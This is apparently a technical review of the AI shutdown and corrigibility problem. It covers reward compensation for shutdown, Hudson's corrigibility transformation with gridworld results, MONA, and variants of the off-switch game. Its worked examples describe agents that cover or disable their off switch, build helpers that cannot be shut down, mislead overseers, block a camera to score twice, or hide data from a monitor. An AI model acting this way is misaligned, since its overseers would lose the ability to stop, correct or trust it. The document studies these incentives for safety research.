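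For an agent that maximizes average reward, the reward rate for being off must exactly match the rate for continuing. If continuing gives 1 per step and being off gives 0.99, the agent will accept any one-time loss of reward to stay on, because a one-time loss doesn't affect the average. If being off gives 1.01, it will accept any one-time loss to get switched off. A discounting agent tolerates a small mismatch if interfering with the button loses more reward than it gains, but only a loss that recurs forever would deter an average-reward agent.

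Even with the right rate, it is hard to meet Holtman's condition that disabling the button must leave the robot worse off. Taping over the button wastes one step, which has no effect on the average, so the robot is indifferent. Designers can break the tie by having it also compare how far its total reward ends up above or below what the average rate would give. Covering the button then scores −1 and leaving it exposed scores 0. Many average-reward algorithms learn such relative values. But adding the same constant to all these values leaves ordinary choices unchanged, so software that records shutdown as 0 could make it look good or bad depending on an arbitrary constant. Martin and colleagues found the same kind of problem with the reward scale.

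Pauses are easier to compensate for because they recur. Suppose a robot repeatedly works for 100 steps, getting a reward of 1 per step, and then stands idle for 10 steps with no reward. Its average reward is 100/110, or about 0.91 per step. Giving it a single reward of 10 for each pause brings the average back to 1.

The right value for g is also not obvious for a learner in a changing world. A robot that has averaged a reward of 1 per step so far may be close to mastering a method that would get it 1.2. If the reward for shutdown is 1 per step, the robot has a reason to stay on. If the shutdown reward is set to the robot's own prediction of its future reward, the robot again has a reason to overestimate.

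### Five questions for each payment

| Question | Nothing | A bonus | Exact compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the world stay fixed and every state be reachable again? | No, but changing prospects can reverse the agent's preference | No, but dangerous abilities must develop slowly enough for people to test for them | No, but the payment must follow every change in the agent's prospects |
| Must learning die away? | No | Not for the incentive, but an exit that is too hard today may not stay so | In practice yes, since fluctuating estimates cause wrong payments |
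| Must values be exact? | No, the direction of the incentive depends only on whether continuing is worth more or less than zero | No, the bonus only has to be large enough | Nearly, and with average reward completely |
| What must the agent know or not know? | To have any incentive, it must know that it can be shut down | It must know what counts as shutdown | It must be unable to inflate its own estimates |
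| What does the result cover? | Shutdown | Shutdown | Shutdown and changes of reward, and pauses if each one is compensated |

A bonus requires the least accuracy, which is an advantage with neural networks, but it is safe only if designers foresee every dangerous ability and every harmful way to get switched off. It also makes the agent's reward harder to change. Goldstein and Robinson accept that a shutdown-seeking agent may resist people who try to give it another goal, because the new goal would make it less likely to shut down. Compensation covers such changes. In Holtman's factory example, the button gives the agent a new reward and leaves it running. But compensation must be calculated accurately, which is one reason to look for agents that have no preference about how long they run and so need no compensation.

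## Rewriting a goal so that it accepts updates

An agent that gives no weight to the future has no preference about how long it runs. With γ = 0, the greenhouse robot considers only the reward for its next step, which is 1 for picking and 0 for covering the button, so it doesn't cover the button. But it would also never spend a step walking to a fuller aisle. Hudson's corrigibility transformation, published in 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, keeps the short horizon and gets foresight from another source. It turns almost any goal into one under which the agent does the same work but accepts shutdown and other changes.

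### When a goal counts as corrigible

Hudson defines a goal as a reward function and a discount factor, and an update as any change to the goal an agent pursues. Shutdown counts as an update because it amounts to replacing the agent with one that does nothing. Designers decide which channels, such as a stop button or a code phrase, may carry proper updates. A goal is corrigible if, in every state, the best actions would stay the same even if proper updates were certain not to happen in some or all future states.

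The first section's robot fails this test. With γ = 0.9, its best action is to cover the button, which is worth 9, while picking is worth 5.26. If presses had no effect, picking would be worth 10 and become the best action. A robot that waves at workers to collect a shutdown bonus also fails, because it would stop waving if presses did nothing.

The definition lets an agent resist improper updates, such as a thief's attempt to reprogram it. It also allows an agent to disable its button for unrelated reasons. If the button's cable makes good string for tying up tomato plants, the robot might cut it whether or not pressing the button works, and its goal would still count as corrigible. Hudson acknowledges that agents may block shutdown as a side effect.

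### Building the new goal

Suppose an agent has a task worth 10, and someone is certain to press its off switch before it finishes. Unplugging the switch subtracts 1 from the agent's reward. An ordinary agent gets 0 if it just works on the task and 9 if it unplugs the switch first, so it unplugs the switch.

Hudson first replaces the agent's reward with the old goal's Q-value and sets the discount factor to 0. As soon as the agent chooses an action, it now receives the full return it would expect from that action under the old goal. The agent keeps its foresight, but the problem remains because unplugging still scores 9 and working still scores 0.

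The next step is to let the agent refuse updates without penalty. Every action now includes a decision to accept or reject any proper update that arrives during it. The "Shut Down" button effectively becomes a "Please Shut Down" button. Under the old goal, working and rejecting updates is now worth the full 10, so the agent has no reason to give up reward by unplugging.

The new goal then scores every action as if the agent had rejected updates, even when it accepts them. This makes accepting and rejecting equally good, and a small bonus δ for accepting breaks the tie. If a₀ means taking action a while rejecting updates and a₁ means taking it while accepting them, the new rewards are

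R(s, a₀) = Q(s, a₀)

R(s, a₁) = Q(s, a₀) + δ

With δ = 0.1, the four possible actions score as follows:

| Action | Old goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work, reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Work, accept updates | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch, reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

The best action is now to work and accept updates. The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives, so it has no reason to provoke a press. The bonus is the same for working and unplugging, so its size doesn't affect the choice between them.

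Hudson has to calculate the Q-value as if the agent would keep rejecting updates, leaving the old goal in control from then on. Suppose the greenhouse robot's estimate were instead based on rejecting a press now but accepting one later. If the robot planned to keep picking, it would value picking at 1 + 0.9 × 5.26 = 5.74, less than the 9 for covering the button.

Under utility indifference, an agent could gain by inflating its own estimates before a shutdown. Hudson avoids this by giving the reward after the agent chooses an action but before it carries the action out. An action that raised the agent's estimates from 10 to 15 would do so too late to affect the reward for that action, and with γ = 0 the agent gives later rewards no weight.

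The transformation also avoids a weakness of Orseau and Armstrong's theorems, which rely on an agent falsely predicting that nobody will override it. Hudson's agent can have an accurate model of the button and the people around it, because it can actually refuse. This matters for a continual learner, whose model of the world should keep improving.

### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson's main theorem applies to every basic goal, meaning one that rewards what happens in the world regardless of which goal the agent has. It states that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until the first update request, an agent that pursues it optimally does as well by the original goal's standard as one that pursues the original goal directly. The transformed goal is corrigible because its reward depends only on what would happen if the agent rejected updates, and in that case it makes no difference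 whether the updates could have taken effect.

The performance guarantee assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions in the same way whichever goal the agent has, apart from some chance that an update fails. Holtman's original proof needed a similar assumption. Hudson expects real violations to favor corrigible agents, because people will probably cooperate with them more readily. Hudson also proves that the new goal lets people interrupt an action partway through, and that no other corrigible goal would do better by the old goal's standard if the agent were sure to keep its goal.

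An agent will be indifferent between blocking updates and allowing them unless blocking them makes it do worse on its goal. The average-reward robot in the previous section is indifferent because taping over its button once doesn't lower its long-run average reward.

The agent must lose nothing by refusing, which is awkward for operators, who usually want a switch that the agent can't refuse. Suppose they install a separate circuit breaker and use it whenever the agent rejects a request. Working and rejecting updates is then worth 0 instead of 10. If unplugging the switch prevents both the request and the use of the breaker, unplugging is still worth 9. Under the new goal, unplugging then scores 9.1 and working scores 0.1. The breaker changes the scores even if the agent never refuses, because they are calculated as if it does.

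In *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a more informal post on the method, Hudson suggests calculating the Q-value while also assuming that the refusal succeeds. This works well if refusals nearly always succeed, but if the breaker always follows a refusal, the agent has to estimate the value of a successful refusal even though none ever occurs.

### New agents and self-modification

The basic transformation doesn't stop an agent from building helpers that nobody can shut down. Hudson's extension lets the agent reject updates to everything it creates, and to everything its creations create, and again scores the agent as if it had rejected them. The agent then gains nothing from a helper's ability to avoid shutdown. But such a helper might still take less effort to build, as in Soares and colleagues' example, where leaving out the shutdown code saves effort worth 0.01. Hudson therefore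 adds a penalty for creating such helpers that is larger than any possible difference between the old goal's Q-values.

This requires a list of the actions that create agents without corrigible goals. Hudson has no general definition of these actions and suggests, as a short-term approximation, including those that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. Oak Lab's planned agent would keep inventing subtasks and learning to solve them, so this approximation might penalize much of its normal learning.

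Another theorem shows that the agent gains nothing by changing its own goal to get easier rewards, because the reward arrives before the action takes effect. This holds even if training has produced a somewhat different goal from the intended one, as long as that goal is also short-sighted and gives the same rewards while the agent still has it.

Both results assume that the agent chooses each action for what that action causes. *Defining corrigible and useful goals* lists this assumption among the method's main theoretical limits, and a reader objected that reinforcement learning shapes a whole policy rather than separate decisions. For example, an evolution strategy that adds up the rewards from a whole run ignores γ. Even with γ set to 0, it would favor a policy that inflated its estimates early, because every later reward would be higher.

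### A warehouse and an orchard

Hudson tested the transformation in two gridworlds. The first adapts Leike and colleagues' warehouse. The agent crosses two cells on its way to a goal worth 32. Each cell has a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown and can be disabled with a button. Only one cell is a proper channel, and the agent can reject only that cell's requests. The agent should disable only the improper channel and accept a shutdown from the proper one.

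In the second gridworld, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each piece of fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision has a 90% chance of triggering a proper update, which switches the agent to a policy of picking only ripe fruit. The agent should neither avoid supervised fruit nor seek it out, and should accept the update if it occurs.

Hudson compared the transformation with four versions of an ordinary actor-critic agent, using 64 training runs in the warehouse and 32 in the orchard. The bonuses in the table are rewards for going through with an update.

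| Agent | Accepted shutdown in the warehouse | Accepted the new policy where fruit was plentiful | Accepted the new policy where fruit was scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Small bonus | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Large bonus | 9% | 96% | 74% |
| Unable to reject updates | 0% | 30% | 65% |
| Transformed goal | 89% | 98% | 95% |

The warehouse sends a shutdown request only 90% of the time, so 89% is close to perfect. The agent that couldn't reject updates disabled the proper shutdown cell in 63% of runs, which is the usual shutdown problem. In the orchard with plentiful fruit, it picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruits, compared with 7.82 for the standard agent.

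The comparison with bonuses is weaker evidence, because the agent evidently hadn't learned to maximize its reward in the 1,024 training episodes. The large bonus in the warehouse was 128, four times the value of the goal, yet the agent collected it in only 9% of runs. With more training it might have accepted more often, or learned to step back onto the cell until a request came. Hudson also prompted language models with a simplified version of the goal, which made them far less likely to disable a monitor.

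### Learning what would happen after a refusal

An agent trained to accept updates rarely sees what happens when it refuses one, but its reward depends on the value of refusing. So before the main training in the warehouse, Hudson put each agent through 512 episodes in which it followed optimal routes and rejected every shutdown.

Much of the evidence comes from steps where no request arrives. Accepting and rejecting have the same result in those steps, so a single step can train both estimates. Training is harder when the agent accepts a request, because it never collects the rewards that would have followed. Hudson suggests replacing those rewards with the current estimate for the last action combined with rejection. This stops the shutdown from lowering the estimate, but it adds no new information.

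For this reason, *Defining corrigible and useful goals* concludes that the agent must sometimes reject a proper update. The post suggests making each refusal independent, so that people can ask again. If the agent refuses 5% of requests, it will refuse three in a row only once in 8,000 times. Hudson conjectures that the refusal rate could fall to zero over time, much as Orseau and Armstrong's cap on obedience rises to 1. In a changing world, however, old estimates become outdated, so a continual learner might have to keep refusing some requests indefinitely. People also tend to press the button in unusual situations, about which uneventful steps provide the least data.

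The reader quoted earlier also objected that the agent has to learn these values before it becomes corrigible, and that this seems feasible only in a simulator. Hudson replied that training could start from a pretrained model that already understands the world, and that any method of training advanced AI outside a simulator faces similar difficulties. Ineffable Intelligence plans not to use pretraining, but its agents could practice refusing in simulated worlds. Sutton and Javed want agents to learn in the real world, where each refusal could do damage.

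### When every step is an update

In Hudson's mathematics, only a change of goal counts as an update, so learning a better way to grip tomatoes doesn't count. But in a neural network, one adjustment can change the agent's skills, its beliefs and whatever goal it has learned. If those adjustments came from outside the proper channels, an agent might have an incentive to avoid experiences that would change it. Hudson therefore requires any learning during an episode to go through a proper channel. If the agent rejects an adjustment, that adjustment can be saved and applied the next time the agent accepts one.

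The theorem guarantees performance only until the first update request. A continual learner is updated at every step, so if every adjustment counts as a request, the guarantee covers only one step.

The scores also become misleading, because they are calculated as if the agent rejects all further learning. Suppose the greenhouse robot's work is worth 10 with its present skill, and practicing a new grip subtracts 1 from the score but would raise the work's value to 20 once the robot learned from it. Without that learning, practice would only waste effort, so under the new goal practice scores 9 and picking scores 10, and the robot never practices.

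Hudson allows for cases where the old goal would favor accepting an update by using the higher of the Q-values for accepting and rejecting it. But if a single yes-or-no decision covers both learning and shutdown, this brings back the incentive to unplug the switch. Suppose work is worth 20 with continued learning and 10 without it, there is a 40% chance of a shutdown request, and unplugging the switch reduces the value by 1 but doesn't interfere with learning.

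| Action | Value if it accepts everything | Value if it rejects everything | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.6 × 20 = 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Unplug the switch, then work | 19 | 9 | 19 |

Hudson mentions that the agent could instead decide separately whether to accept each kind of update. If its options are scored on the assumption that it accepts learning but rejects shutdown, working scores 20 and unplugging scores 19, so it leaves the switch alone. The designers then have to distinguish learning from correction.

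One way to distinguish corrections from learning is by their source. Changes that an operator sends through the button or a control panel would count as corrections, and changes that the agent's own learning algorithm computes would count as learning. This works for shutdown and for replacing a reward function stored outside the network, but not when people correct the agent by teaching it. Suppose the robot has learned to go after red objects, and its owner spends a month giving it low rewards for collecting watering cans. The owner means these lessons as a correction, but they count as learning under this rule, so the transformation doesn't remove any incentive to avoid them. Mistakes in what an agent has learned are among Hudson's main reasons for wanting corrigible goals, and further learning is the most natural way to fix them in a continual learner. A later section covers incentives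 to influence a reward that the agent is still learning.

### Mistakes in the value that serves as the reward

Errors in the Q-value don't affect the choice between accepting and rejecting an update, because both scores use the same estimate. If the estimate for working is 7 instead of 10, accepting scores 7.1 and rejecting scores 7. This is an advantage over exact compensation, where a wrong estimate gives the agent a reason to seek or avoid shutdown.

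The choice between working and unplugging is more fragile. In the example, an error of more than 1 in the agent's estimates could make unplugging look better, and a larger δ wouldn't help because both actions receive it. Long horizons make this worse, as they did for Q-learning.

When the reward is an estimate, the agent also pursues whatever the estimate overvalues. Normally this corrects itself, because the critic still learns from the old goal's actual rewards. Suppose picking is worth 10, and the critic values flooding an aisle at 15 when it is really worth 2. After a few floods, the estimate falls and the robot stops.

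But suppose workers press the button whenever the robot starts a flood, and restart it later. If the robot always accepts the press, it never sees the result of flooding, so its estimate for flooding stays at 15 and it tries again after each restart. If it rejects 5% of presses and each rejection moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 2, the estimate falls below 10 after five rejections. That takes about 100 presses on average, and the aisle floods five times. The workers could correct the estimate directly, but only if they know which estimate is wrong.

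Hudson also considers a critic that tries to make its predictions come true by steering the agent towards predictable actions. The suggested remedy is for two critics to compete on accuracy, so that neither gains from influencing the agent's choice.

### Getting foresight from people instead

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler kind of short-sighted training. The agent maximizes only its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing how the action turns out.

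In one gridworld used to test MONA, an agent is supposed to push a single box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score again. Agents trained with a long horizon learned to do this, while agents trained with MONA did not.

Short-sightedness alone doesn't make an agent corrigible. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval score reflects perfect foresight, MONA produces the best policy for the original reward. In the greenhouse example from the first section, that policy covers the button. MONA would prevent this only if the overseer disapproved of covering the button regardless of the reward it would bring. The agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

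An agent that relies on the overseer won't learn good strategies that people fail to recognize. Suppose that a new way of pruning is worth 12 and the usual way 10, but the worker expects the new way to be worth only 8. A MONA robot keeps to the usual way. Hudson's robot can discover the better one, because its Q-values come from experience. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised expert Go players and which MONA would have had great difficulty finding. They don't recommend the method for current systems. But MONA doesn't always reduce real performance. When language models wrote both programs and the tests for them, MONA earned less training reward than ordinary reinforcement learning but produced programs that did better on separate tests.

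Because Hudson's method learns from outcomes, it avoids most of this drawback but keeps any faults in the original reward. If blocking the camera raises the old goal's Q-value, the transformed agent will block it, though it will accept a request to stop. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem when they based approval on what happened after an action. In a simulated loan office, a model learned to hide an applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model that made the final decisions detected it.

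MONA is a poor fit for the agents that Silver and Sutton describe, which are meant to learn from consequences. A continual learner would also need approval at every step for years, so a model would probably have to provide most of it. If that model kept learning from the results of the agent's actions, its approval would gradually come to reflect outcomes, and MONA would revert to ordinary reinforcement learning.

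## The off-switch game when the agent can observe its reward

MONA builds people's judgment into the reward, but it gives the agent no reason of its own to consult them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for such a reason in *The Off-Switch Game*. Their robot maximizes value for a person without knowing exactly what that person values, and it treats a press of its off switch as evidence about those values.

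The off-switch game belongs to a framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a person and a robot share one reward function that only the person knows. The robot never receives the reward as a signal and has to infer it from what the person does. Silver and Sutton's agents, by contrast, would receive reward at every step.

### Acting, switching off or waiting

Suppose the greenhouse robot is deciding whether to cut back an old bed of vines. Cutting has a value U to the grower, which could be positive or negative. The grower knows U, while the robot only assigns a probability to each possible value. The robot can bypass its off switch and cut at once, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the grower to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

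If the grower always decides correctly, waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, or max(U, 0). Without asking, the robot has to choose between an average of E[U] and a certain 0. The gain from waiting is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain is never negative. For every value of U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, the gain is greater than zero. When E[U] is positive, the gain equals the average harm the grower prevents.

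The argument requires presses to depend on U. In the first section's greenhouse, a worker pressed the button one time in ten, whatever the robot was doing. Such a press carries no information about U, and the robot does worse by leaving itself exposed to it.

Now suppose the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The gain is then

Δ = σ · φ(1/σ) − Φ(−1/σ)

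where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. With σ = 1, this gives 0.2420 − 0.1587 = 0.083. With σ = 0.5 it is 0.004, and with σ = 0.25 only 0.000002. Reducing the uncertainty to a quarter divides the gain by more than 40,000, because a harmful U is then four standard deviations below the mean instead of one.

The proof needs only a positive gain from waiting, however small, but it assumes that asking loses no value. If asking loses 0.01, waiting is still worthwhile at σ = 1 but not at σ = 0.5. An error of a few thousandths in the robot's value estimates could have the same effect.

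### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

Suppose that the grower makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the value of U. Let G be the benefit from cases where U is positive and L the harm from cases where U is negative, both averaged over all cases. Compared with acting at once, waiting loses eG in benefit through mistaken refusals and avoids (1 − e)L in harm through correct ones, so waiting is better only if e is below L/(G + L).

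Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a less harmful pattern of error, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. The human lets the robot act with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), so the human is almost always right when β is close to 0 and chooses almost at random when β is very large. If the robot's belief about U is normal with positive mean μ and variance σ², waiting is better than acting exactly when β is below σ²/(2μ). This condition comes from comparing a benefit of size u with a harm of the same size. The robot's belief gives odds of exp(2μu/σ²) in favor of the benefit, while the human's odds of judging correctly are exp(u/β). Waiting is better when the human's odds are higher.

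| Standard deviation σ (mean 1) | Gain with a perfect human | Waiting pays if the error rate is below | Waiting pays if β is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 7.1% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.42% | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | 0.000002 | 0.00018% | 0.031 |

At σ = 0.25, even the forgiving model requires the probability that the human wrongly stops an action worth 1 to be below one in ten trillion.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human mistakes. The robot's best choice depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average benefit if it is good, the average harm if it is bad, and how reliably the human decides in each case. Suppose that cutting the vines has a 90% chance of being worth 5 and a 10% chance of doing harm worth 20. Acting at once is worth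 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. If the grower stops every bad plan, waiting is better than acting as long as the grower stops fewer than 44% of the good ones. If the grower approves everything, waiting and acting are worth the same. So when an action looks good on average, a supervisor who stops too many good plans gives the robot more reason to bypass the switch than one who approves everything.

### What a stream of rewards does to the uncertainty

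If a continual learner maximizes the reward it observes, it has no uncertainty about its goal for the grower to resolve. Suppose a scale gives the robot a reward of 1 for each tray of tomatoes it picks, and the grower vetoes one tray in ten to keep the fruit for seed. Waiting for the grower's decision earns the robot an average of 0.9 per tray, while picking at once earns 1. The veto is evidence of what the grower wants, but the robot maximizes the reward from the scale.

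The robot may still be unsure how much reward an action will bring, and people may know. A worker who stops it at the entrance to a flooded aisle saves it from losing reward. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) therefore counts an agent's goal as "settled" only if the agent is also sure that it pursues the goal competently. An agent that doubts its competence has some reason to keep its supervisors, but this reason weakens as the robot learns where the floods are.

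A designer could instead have the robot treat rewards as evidence about U. Suppose each reward equals U plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the robot's initial uncertainty about U is also 1. After n rewards from the same kind of action, its uncertainty is 1/√(1 + n). Three rewards reduce it to 0.5 and fifteen to 0.25, so if the robot's mean estimate of U stays at 1, it goes from the first row of the table above to the last in fifteen steps.

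In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. They note that a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn from that source, and then decide for itself. An agent that keeps learning from observed reward has such a source at every step.

If the rewards are accurate, this is fine, because a robot that has learned what the grower wants doesn't need to keep asking. The danger comes from errors that recur, because averaging removes only random noise. If the scale counts watering cans as tomatoes every time, then after fifteen such rewards the robot is as certain as it would be with a good scale, and it will attribute the grower's objections to human error.

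Many learning algorithms don't represent uncertainty. Ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each action, so its σ in the game is zero from the start. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are only partly rational, a robot won't leave its switch alone unless it is uncertain. The paper therefore warns against building AI systems on models that leave out uncertainty.

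### What would keep the robot asking

Most of the guarantees in earlier sections required that learning converge. Deference in the off-switch game requires the robot to stay uncertain, so it might help if U keeps changing. Suppose that U drifts between one reward and the next by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. With the same noise as before, the robot's uncertainty before each decision settles at about 0.32, and if the mean is again 1, the gain from waiting is only 0.00009. If the standard deviation of the drift is 0.5, the uncertainty settles at 0.80 and the gain is 0.04. Changing preferences therefore preserve deference only if they change quickly compared with how fast rewards reveal them.

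New situations are more promising. A robot that has cut back fifteen beds of vines may know nothing about pruning a lemon tree, so its uncertainty about the tree could return to 1 and the gain to 0.083. If Sutton and Javed are right that the world is far bigger than any agent, such situations will never run out. But the robot must recognize them as new, and a neural network may extend its confidence about vines to lemon trees. The grower must also be a better judge than the robot, which is less likely with a method of pruning that nobody has tried.

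The designer could also tell the robot that its rewards may share a hidden error. Suppose this error is equally likely to be positive or negative and has a standard deviation of 1. The robot's uncertainty about U then never falls below 0.71, however many rewards it sees. The gain from waiting stays at 0.025 or more, and waiting is worthwhile as long as the grower errs less than 2.4% of the time. The grower's decisions would be valuable because they provide information that the scale can't. They would also gradually reveal the hidden error, after which the robot would ask less. This behavior is right if the designer has described the possible errors correctly.

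Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who exaggerates a robot's uncertainty by making it treat its information as less reliable than it is. This strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but the robot did the most good when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty reduced that good by more when the robot had more actions to choose from, as a general-purpose agent would.

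### When the robot's model is wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey describes a robot whose programmers may have made a sign error. One action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In one case out of ten, the robot has the wrong formula, 2 + 52θ. It then calculates that the action is worth either 2 or 54, so it prefers the action to the safe alternative whatever it believes about θ.

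Asking the robot to shut down doesn't help, because under its formula shutting down is never the better choice, so it treats the request as a mistake. The sign error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5. Since nobody can gain more than 2 in this game, the human is better off without the robot. More data wouldn't help either, because the robot would interpret all of it using the wrong formula.

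If the programmers instead hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the human can request the safe alternative and shut the robot down if it does something else, which gives an average result of 0.9. But a faulty robot may avoid the places where it can receive the command. Carey therefore recommends a small, verified shutdown module that can override the rest of the system. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it.

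Carey also examined a safeguard in which the robot follows orders for a trial period and starts deciding for itself only if its model predicted those orders well. A robot that cannot tell shutting down apart from some other action would pass this test, because it would appear to predict the human perfectly, and would then ignore every shutdown command.

*Human Control* gives four conditions under which a CIRL agent never stays on when an attentive person would have switched it off. The agent must be able to work out the person's values from its observations, know what the person has observed, and be able to carry out the shutdown. The person must never request a shutdown that does more harm than good. Such an agent shuts down because it agrees with the request. People most need the switch when the agent has misunderstood what they value, and the conditions offer no protection in that case.

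### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that a robot with exactly the human's goals may bypass even a perfectly rational human.

In the paper's example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code it has obtained is the old or new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

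| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of (5 − 1)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The human can then infer that the code is new whenever the assistant asks.

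Garber and colleagues proved that if the human knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without doing any worse. If the assistant knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer, even if neither of them knows the full situation. A continual learner with years of sensor data and a good memory of its users would move towards the second case.

Between these extremes, sensible precautions can make the assistant ask the human less often. In a variant with three operating-system versions, the assistant always asks when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When the human can see the whole number, the assistant does best by asking about only one of the two types of code. The average result rises from 1 to 1.33, but the human has less control. Allowing the assistant to send short messages can also reduce how often it asks. If it can report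 everything it has observed, always asking is again among the best plans, but an agent that has learned from millions of camera images could hardly report them all.

### Declining free information

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that even a robot that is uncertain and has an accurate model may not defer. In Neth's example, a digital assistant, Rob, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice has a 60% chance of approving, and the booking's average value when she approves is 30, so asking is worth 18. If Rob is more confident and the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

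That small advantage disappears if Rob mishears Alice too often. If noise on the line turns yes into no, or no into yes, with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so booking at once is better when e is above about 1.2%. In the case where Rob is less confident, asking is better until e reaches about 31%.

Neth's other objection is to the theorem behind the game, which says that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected value and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A cautious agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may decline free information because it could be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so real agents can only approximate it. An agent that knows this may sometimes have good reason to decline free information too. The objection is especially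 strong for a continual learner whose network tends to lose what it learned earlier, because such an agent would be right to doubt how it will handle the grower's answer.

### More rounds and more agents

The original game ends after one decision. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave, points out that in a longer game, a robot that is shut down also loses everything it could have learned and done afterwards. In the vine example with σ = 1, the grower stops the robot 15.9% of the time, and the gain from waiting is 0.083. If being stopped is permanent and the robot's later work is worth more than about 0.53, the expected loss of that work exceeds the gain from waiting. With γ = 0.9 and later steps worth 1 each, the later work is worth 9, so the robot bypasses the switch.

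The theorem applies again if the grower accounts for all that later work before pressing the off switch. But the grower must then judge years of future work correctly instead of one bed of vines. The game is therefore better suited to vetoing single actions, after which the robot carries on, than to shutdown.

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) studied repeated decisions in which an agent learns when to ask. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and a human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can intervene only if the agent asks. Overman and Bayati proved that if the two sides' incentives are related in a particular way and asking is a burden for the agent, any extra autonomy that benefits the agent can't harm the human. In a gridworld with lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava and the human learned to oversee it there, and together they avoided all violations.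 Overman and Bayati also trained two 30-billion-parameter language models to cooperate in this way on tool-use tasks, which reduced safety violations.

In these experiments, the agent deferred because its reward penalized violations, so deference can persist even when the agent is certain of its goal. But someone has to detect the violations. The agent also learns only whether to ask, while the policy that proposes actions stays fixed. In a continual learner, that policy would keep changing too.

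Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether agents that each defer when alone will still defer as a group. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, calculated when two agents would both choose supervision, which depended on how rational the agents thought the human was and which game they thought they were playing. When the agents were unsure whether their interests conflicted, one agent's preference for supervision sometimes grew as the human became less rational.

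### Ranking safety above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) rewards deference directly instead of relying on uncertainty. The agent has five utilities, weighted so that the safety utilities outweigh the task. The weights in this example satisfy Nayebi's conditions when the task is worth between −1 and 1 and side effects are either absent or total.

| Utility | Score | Weight |
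|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approval | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 7 |
| Keeping the off switch working | 0, or as low as −1 if the switch becomes less likely to work | 5 |
| Telling the truth | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | 4 |
| Avoiding side effects | 0, or as low as −1 if other goals become easier or harder to reach | 3 |
| Doing the task | −1 to 1 | 1 |

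The worst result of waiting is 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. The best result of acting without approval is −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. Waiting is therefore better whatever the agent knows or believes and however often the human errs. Nayebi uses comparisons like this to prove that in a single round, an agent following the best policy always waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, avoids side effects and only then pursues the task.

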